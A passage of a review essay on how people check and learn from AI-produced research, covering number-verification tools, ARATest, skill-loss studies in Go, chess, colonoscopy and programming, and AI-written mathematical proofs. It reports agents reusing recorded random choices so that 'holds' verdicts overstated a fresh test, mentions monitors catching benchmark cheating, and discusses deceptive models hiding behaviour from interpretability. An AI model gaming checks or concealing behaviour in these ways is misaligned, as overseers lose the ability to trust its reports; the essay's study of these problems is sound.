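| Error of the proposed method (0.045) | The standard deviation from a different experiment |
| Extra operations needed by a quantum circuit (1.57 times) | A log entry saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |

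A check that searched the agent's files for each number accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did better when given the same evidence as the human labellers, but still accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a simple program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were properly supported. It certified only about a third of the supported numbers, so a number it doesn't certify may well be right.

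This program modestly extends a reader's understanding by pointing to the entry behind each number it certifies, so the reader can look it up. But it can't assess the quality of the experiment. The AI judge's verdicts also call for some caution, because a second AI judge that graded 30 of the papers passed 12, while the first had passed 6.

### Tests that no person checked

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a system that turns a paper's claims into tests a computer can run. An AI agent specifies which numbers a claim compares, in which cases, and how much difference to allow for rounding. Fixed code then labels the claim as upheld, violated or inconclusive. When a claim is violated, the system saves the numbers responsible so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

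For example, one paper reported that its method trained a language model 8.4 times faster than a rival. The training times in its table were 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of about 8.66, and rounding can't explain the difference. The paper's authors confirmed the error. ARATest found a similar mistake in another paper, whose authors also confirmed it. Such a finding is close to a certificate because a reader can check it with a calculator, without trusting the system.

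ARATest could settle only 40 of the 243 claims that He and colleagues gave it. It found that 32 held and 8 were violated, but half of the violations came from errors or changes that AI introduced when converting the papers into a form ARATest could read. Most of the claims it couldn't settle needed a different method of checking.

The system can also send agents to rerun a paper's code and collect new results. He and colleagues tried this in an automated campaign on three papers, and no person checked its runs or verdicts. Only 7 of 60 scheduled runs produced complete reports. These contained 11 verdicts, six "holds" and five "inconclusive".

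Some of the successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. For one paper, agents were supposed to repeat an experiment with new random choices or with the data in a new order. In three of the four batches where the claim held, they reused a choice or an order already recorded in the evidence. In their paper, He and colleagues disclose this, and the system saves the code changes, logs and measurements a person would need to discover it. A user who reads only the word "holds" would think the claim had survived a new test. Even a proper rerun would show only that the result recurred, without explaining why.

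### Two readings of the results

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the April trial, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research "is already practical". The August trial supports this conclusion. A laboratory that knows which failure it wants to fix, and has several good benchmarks for it, can let agents search for a fix and then measure the result on tests the agents haven't seen. It doesn't need to trust the agents' account of their own work.

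Trials on measurable problems therefore provide little evidence about harder cases, where the results can't be scored. Trust matters least on measurable problems, because a bad fix is likely to show up in the scores. No benchmark can settle whether a new model is safe to release, so a laboratory that puts this question to an agent has to rely much more on the agent's judgment. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions closer to this one, and the agents did badly.

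The two readings are compatible, but each needs a qualification. A score makes failure easier to see but doesn't make success likely, as Epoch's agents and the attempt on Claude Sonnet 4 showed. Even on measurable problems, people have to trust that the benchmarks measure what they care about and that the monitors caught the cheating.

The interpretations differ most on what should happen next. Anthropic hopes that better methods of weak-to-strong supervision could train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, so that success on measurable problems would carry over to problems that are harder to measure. But a high PGR on chat, mathematics and code would not establish that these agents judge fuzzy work well, so someone would have to show that separately. Chen and colleagues raise the related problem that some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, which would leave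 agents that work by improving a score with no score to improve.

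## How AI use changes human skill over time

When people hand research to agents, they lose some of the practice that taught them to judge research. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this an "irony of automation". People have to take over when an automated system fails, but relying on the system weakens the skills they need to do so. The experiments on human checkers used sessions of a few hours, too short to reveal such a loss.

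Suppose a researcher can find 5 of the 10 bugs in a program alone and 8 with an AI assistant, so she performs better with it. After a year of working this way, she might find only 4 without it, which would mean she had lost skill. She might also have gained a new concept by learning from the assistant to recognise a kind of bug that nobody in her field knew about. All three things can happen to the same person, so a rise in performance with the AI is weak evidence of skill without it.

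Companies mostly see how people perform while using AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data are much better for studying how people apply the skills they already have than for studying whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding skill on that scale.

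### Go professionals after AlphaGo

The best evidence that experts can learn from superhuman AI comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and by 2017 players had access to other superhuman programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They measured the quality of each move by using the program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after KataGo's preferred move, and counted a smaller gap between the two estimates as a better decision.

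Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. The move that first left a familiar sequence was on average 0.61 points worse on the quality index than other moves before the programs arrived, and 0.09 points worse afterwards.

Memorising the programs' openings can't explain the whole improvement in players' scores. When Shin and colleagues left out the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99 per cent of opening sequences are new by move 21, so nobody could have memorised the right replies. Players' replies just after an opponent departed from the program's best line also improved.

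The study can only compare play before and after the programs arrived, because they reached the whole profession at about the same time and left no comparison group. Something else could have changed around 2016, though a coincidence seems unlikely after such a long flat period. The study also counts a move as better when KataGo rates it higher, which is a fair standard in Go because the programs beat all human players.

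### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what they could learn from Go programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract knowledge from AlphaZero's network and teach it to people directly. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without imitating human games.

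AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it chooses a move. Schut and colleagues took the line it preferred and several lines it rejected, and recorded the network's activations at each position. They then looked for a direction *v* that used as few of the activation's numbers as possible and satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at every step *t*, where *z*⁺ₜ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ from a rejected one. If AlphaZero chose its line because it gave the pieces more room, for instance, *v* should measure something like room. When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.

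The method produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless for teaching. To find difficult ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They also required that each concept be teachable to another AI. To test this, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Finally, they dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived, so the concepts shown to people are not a representative sample of what AlphaZero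 learned.

Four leading grandmasters took part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

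| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's analysis | New puzzles solved afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because these rises and falls, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply at least 0.3. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the gain, but the result is less certain than the published figure implies.

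A bigger weakness is that the experiment had no control group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's analysis. The AI students did have a control, and those that studied a concept's examples improved more than those that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may simply have noticed that the answers tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas anyway, but they call the study only a proof of concept.

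One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a black pawn into advancing, then brought it back to the central square. The detour seems pointless until much later in the line, when AlphaZero gives up its queen. The sacrifice works because the pawn's advance has left the black king exposed, and it would lose if the pawn had not moved.

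After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster could explain why provoking the pawn was useful. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept, but then solved two of the four new ones. The players received no name or description for any concept, and Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may miss part of what AlphaZero represents. The players could still check each line on the board, even though nobody could fully state the idea that connected the puzzles.

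### Doctors who work with AI detection

The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Many hospitals now use software that marks possible growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI software, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or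 the season could have caused some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. They counted examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a less established measure than adenoma detection.

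| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. Their detection rate was also higher afterwards than at the start, but the three doctors with the highest starting rates did 71 per cent of the later examinations, up from 41 per cent. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, almost none of the increase remained. The experienced doctors showed no statistically significant differences between the periods.

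The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided examinations while the doctors were still using the software for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues waited until the software was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once people go back to working alone. That would be reassuring for doctors who give up the software, but few people plan to give up AI. The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes detection rates as low as about 23 per cent.

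Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite Okumura and colleagues, who found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall in the three years after the software was introduced, though the experience doctors gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with such software later did better without it than conventionally trained ones, but the study included only six doctors.

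### Learning to program with an assistant

Beginners who use AI may never acquire a skill, unlike the experienced doctors, who already had one to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

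The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent difference (*p* = 0.01). It wasn't significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI had more practice debugging. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. Anthropic says it ran the trial partly because people will still need skills such as debugging to catch errors when AI writes most of the code.

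The results seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
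| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The highest scorers let the assistant write their code, as did those who delegated everything, but they then asked it questions about the result. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than time spent on it. But the groups were tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Testing whether the questions caused the learning would require randomly assigning people to different ways of using the assistant.

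Other experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) describes randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but once it was gone they did worse and were more likely to give up. The paper suggests this happened because people had come to expect immediate answers. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last round, and the paper links the harm to help that replaces a person's own reasoning.

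All these experiments were short, and Shen and Tamkin's participants had little reason to master Trio, since they earned a flat fee and were told to finish quickly. People learning a tool for their job might try harder. On the other hand, a chat assistant makes people describe their problem. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need much less from their users, to harm learning more.

It may also be hard to get people to practise without AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25 to 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

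### Models that teach people their concepts

If questions and explanations protect learning, a model could be designed to provide them without waiting for the user to ask. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose this as a way for people to keep up with AI in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In agentic interpretability, a model actively helps a person understand it through a long conversation, adapting its explanations to what that person seems to know. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as tracing circuits, in which researchers examine the inside of the network themselves.

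The main example builds on the AlphaZero experiment, in which the grandmasters had only fixed lines of analysis to study. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres. It could then name a new concept, set puzzles just beyond the player's ability, and answer questions about why the player's move was worse.

Researchers could test whether the teaching worked by asking the person to predict what the model would do in new cases. For example, if the model had explained how it rates answers, the person should be able to tell which of two new answers it would rate higher. If researchers have no way to check the predictions, they could test whether the person gets better at the task itself, such as winning chess games.

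Kim and colleagues concede that the approach is poorly suited to models that might be deceptive. A conversation can miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model could hide it deliberately. For high-stakes work such as searching for hidden goals, they recommend inspective methods. They partly address the problem with "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while switching off or strengthening parts of its network. A lying model would have to keep its answers consistent with changes it did not control. They also argue that most current models are cooperative enough to learn from, so people should use this period to catch up with them.

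Even an honest model may explain its own workings badly, because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, models often can't accurately report why they behave as they do. Testing whether people can predict the model's behaviour from its explanations would catch many honest mistakes, because the predictions would fail. The test offers less protection against a model that recognises it and behaves as it has taught people to expect. The AlphaZero study avoided this problem because the researchers took the concepts from the network's activations and the players could check the moves themselves. Agentic interpretability is still a proposal, and its examples are hypothetical.

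### From board games to alignment research

Mistakes in Go and chess are unusually easy to learn from. A player can ask a program about any move, get a reliable evaluation within seconds, and see from the result of a game who was right. A laboratory that asks an AI whether ten experiments show that a model is safe gets an answer of unknown quality, and might discover an error only after a disaster. Colonoscopy falls in between, because a doctor who misses a growth usually gets no signal at the time. Without prompt feedback, people learn less from their mistakes, and a decline in their skill can go unnoticed for longer.

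The rules of Go also stay the same, so what a professional learned from a program in 2017 still worked in 2021. Alignment researchers, by contrast, study systems that developers keep replacing. Someone who spent months learning to steer the erratic base models of early 2023 gained a real skill, but much of it is of little use with agents that plan and act for days. General skills, such as spotting a badly designed experiment, should last longer, but people stop practising them when agents design the experiments.

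Professional players have a strong reason to maintain their own skill because they compete without a program's help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that having such a reason matters. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that does not enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI-style practice improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for leading contests. The paper's explanation is that contests that ban AI admit people who use it to support their practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute. The study is observational, so it can't show that such contests make people learn. Alignment researchers rarely face a test of what they can do without AI.

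No published study appears to have measured how AI use changes the skills of machine-learning researchers. *Position*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in scientific teams, warns that junior scientists are especially at risk, but the evidence it cites comes from programmers and other users of AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that experts also rely too much on AI, particularly just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Alignment researchers often work just outside what they know, because each new generation of models raises problems nobody has worked on before.

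Experts can also improve and still fall behind AI. Go professionals play better than they did in 2015 but have not caught up with the programs. After studying AlphaZero's analysis, the chess grandmasters still missed its move in 27 of 51 puzzles. If a player's rating rises by 50 points while the best program's rises by 200, the player has improved, but the gap has grown by 150 points.

However, people don't have to match a system to check its work. The grandmaster who missed the bishop's detour could follow the idea once the analysis was on the board. For oversight, people need to get better at checking work as fast as the work gets harder to check, and neither the Go study nor the chess study measured whether they do. A laboratory could measure this by giving its researchers a fresh set of flawed studies every year, written by the latest models, and counting how many flaws they find with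 and without AI. If only the unaided count fell, the researchers would be growing more dependent on their tools. If both counts fell, their ability to check would be falling behind even with the tools.

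## What mathematicians understood after AI produced the proof

Until recently, people could check a mathematical proof only by following its reasoning, so anyone who had checked one had some idea why the theorem was true. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how proof assistants let people check a proof without understanding it. In 2026 mathematicians received machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures that nobody could yet explain. Their efforts to understand these proofs are some of the best evidence of how well people can follow research that AI completed first.

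### Computer proofs before AI

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to show that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map, a check that nobody could repeat by hand.

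Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether this was a proof. He thought mathematicians should be able to survey a proof, meaning look it over and take in the whole argument. In his view, if they accepted the four-colour theorem without doing so, they were letting something like experimental evidence into mathematics. Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that an argument nobody can survey may still be a proof.

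In a 1994 essay, the Fields medalist William Thurston attributed the dispute to mathematicians' wish to understand a result as well as know that it is true. He thought doubts about the theorem had little to do with it. He measured success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

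The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied partly on computer calculations. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 per cent certain. Hales then started a project to check the proof by machine, which ran from 2003 to 2014. The formal version removed the remaining doubt, but people had written the original argument and could already explain it.

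### Fermat's Last Theorem

The first major AI formalisation of 2026 also started from a proof that people understood, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September Anthropic announced that an internal model had written a complete version in Lean in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who had £1 million to spend over five years on formalising a more modern proof, gives his reaction in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

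Buzzard compiled the 13.4 million lines of code and ran Comparator on them, and the proof passed. He wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about mathematics from the proof, because it followed the early literature and he was already 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem. He still had to produce a document he had promised his funders, which would let people explore the modern proof, and he doubted that Anthropic would write one.

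He was also excited that formalisation would show exactly what some papers in his field assume. These papers rely on results that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down, and a machine can't check a proof that leaves those results unstated. Formalisation can therefore improve people's understanding of a proof they thought they knew, even if it adds no new ideas.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

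The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and many researchers assumed that no method could do substantially better. They also assumed that finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network requires about *n*³ steps. From these assumptions they inferred that many other problems were hard too.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. For a million numbers, the first saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the result matters for theory rather than practice.

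Claude found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, and they published their paper on 5 October.

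In those few weeks, the mathematicians simplified the algorithm, improved it and found further uses for it. They had tried a similar approach with different algebraic identities and failed. They also replaced one of Claude's steps with results that other researchers had already published. Anthropic had the main results checked in Lean only after the paper was complete, so in this case people understood the proof before it was machine-checked.

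Nine days later, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a simpler argument with smaller savings. The algorithm has to calculate many sums of the form *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂. They set *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂, choose any numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, and use the fact that the sum equals

Σⱼ [(*x*₁ + *p*ⱼ)(*y*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ) + (*x*₂ − *p*ⱼ)*y*ⱼ] − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃), where *j* runs from 1 to 3.

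This takes seven multiplications instead of two, but the *x*s and *y*s can be anything, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that *k* different sums share each of the first six products. Each sum then needs one multiplication of its own and an average of 6/*k* shared ones. If *k* is 81, that makes about 1.07 multiplications per sum instead of 2, and the saving grows as the algorithm repeats the step. A reader can check the identity with school algebra and see where the speed comes from, which they couldn't learn from a message that Lean had accepted the proof.

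### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge did not have such an explanation ready when he announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had chosen the approach, starting from a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and Claude had supplied key steps. Hindustan Times reports that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that he warned his summary of them "might make zero sense".

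Mathematicians could still confirm within a day that the proof was correct. Xataka applies four questions that Buzzard had published the week before: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The statement came from Lean's shared mathematical library, so Alpöge had not written it himself. Dozens of people compiled the code, Comparator confirmed it proved the statement, and every kernel accepted it. These checks also guard against the kind of exploit behind the false Collatz disproof.

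Explanations followed quickly but are still incomplete. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in five days. They also released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the main argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a much simpler case, a whole number between −1,024 and 1,024 that is divisible by 1,024 has to be zero.

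Other people have produced expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, largely with AI, but nobody has fully reviewed them. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write an expanded account. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) notes that the 265-page second version of Rubinstein's account still lacked proofs of several intermediate results. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED, in *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*, that mathematicians working together could reduce the proof to under 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

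People have made the most progress on a related argument in a simpler setting. Alpöge's announcement included a footnote suggesting a new proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne, and someone uploaded an AI-generated expansion of the footnote. Zhang (2026) found that account poorly polished and wrote a clearer one for other mathematicians in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II*.

### Exotic spheres

On 4 December OpenAI released six papers by an internal model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed exotic spheres, which are spaces that can be stretched continuously into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere but cannot be matched to it smoothly. The main paper is 177 pages long, according to MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026).

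Lean has checked that exotic spheres exist, but IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* reports that the Lean proof differs from the one in the papers. The main paper distinguishes the spheres with Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, whereas the Lean proof counts solutions to certain equations from physics. A topologist could therefore understand all 177 pages without knowing how the Lean proof works. The Lean proof also doesn't cover the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many different exotic spheres.

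The first reactions came too early to show how hard the papers are to understand. According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), Paul Wedrich of the University of Hamburg said mathematicians had only begun to study the details. Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford was enthusiastic and said the proof contained new ideas and drew partly on his own work.

### What mathematicians disagree about

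Many mathematicians accept that the proofs are correct but complain that they have learned little from them. Two weeks after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "the paper is not written for humans", though he thought a serious rewrite could make it useful. Terence Tao compared the Riemann proof to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the landscape barren.

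Tao's concern is partly about what a finished proof leaves out. He calls the knowledge surrounding a proof its "penumbra", according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. A mathematician who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, and this shapes how they write up the one that works. A shorter version of an AI proof may reveal the main idea, but it won't supply the lessons people would have learned from their own failed attempts.

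Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge by imagining a library that contains every possible book. Alpöge had found the volume containing this proof, Calegari argued, and never claimed to be its author in the usual sense. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote.

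Calegari's position is reasonable for one famous theorem, because many experts want to understand it, but it is harder to apply to everything AI now produces. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once in October, after spending an average of three hours of computing on each solution. One mathematician reading one manuscript a week would need about 14 years to finish them. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic has published a machine-checked proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, with a note that no human mathematician has checked it.

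Sometimes mathematicians can't read the proof because it hasn't been released. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI has withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while five physicists decide what to do with it.

### How quickly people caught up

The time people needed to explain a result varied a great deal.

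| Result | When AI's proof appeared | What people could explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line | August | By November, a new proof based on older human papers |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up | 8 September | Very little after two weeks |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | September (shared privately) | A full account by 5 October |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | The argument in half a page within weeks |
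| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | An outline in 15 steps within about ten days |

People seem to have caught up fastest when the AI had combined ideas they already knew. The 3SUM algorithm builds on a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, asks whether people could have combined two older papers to reach Claude's August result 26 years earlier. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he reduced OpenAI's 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to half a page, according to Superinteressante. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had already toyed with, while the Riemann proof looked completely different at first glance.

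AI has probably sped up the explanations too. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof, and Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications. The two directed the work, criticised the agents' arguments and took responsibility for the paper. But no comparable group of mathematicians worked without AI, so nobody knows how much time it saved. A shorter proof is not always clearer. The readable version of the Riemann code is about four times as long as the compact one. An AI-written exposition can also contain errors even when the formal proof is correct, as with the Navier–Stokes paper.

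### What carries over to alignment

Alignment researchers could accept a machine-checked proof first and work out why it holds later, but only for claims they can state exactly, which rules out most claims about a model's honesty. If a claim can't be stated exactly, a proof checker can't verify the argument for it, so people have to follow the argument to check it.

An exact statement also makes AI explanations safer to use. Sernau and colleagues could let Claude delete more than 99 per cent of the Riemann code because Lean would reject any version that no longer proved the theorem. If an agent condensed a large body of safety research into a few studies, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, it might drop the one result that contradicted the rest. Their proposed test of the condensed studies might catch this, but it would give much weaker assurance than Lean's kernel.

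Mathematicians can also wait. If they need another year to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the result will still be true and the delay will harm few people. But a laboratory relies on a model's safety assessment from the day it releases the model, and may have replaced the model by the time anyone understands the argument behind the assessment.

Understanding a result also helps people judge how far it extends. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could show that their algorithm speeds up many other problems, and could identify a closely related problem it does not help with, the balanced version of a triangle-finding problem. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers had to test the agents' best weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4 to learn that it produced no significant improvement there.
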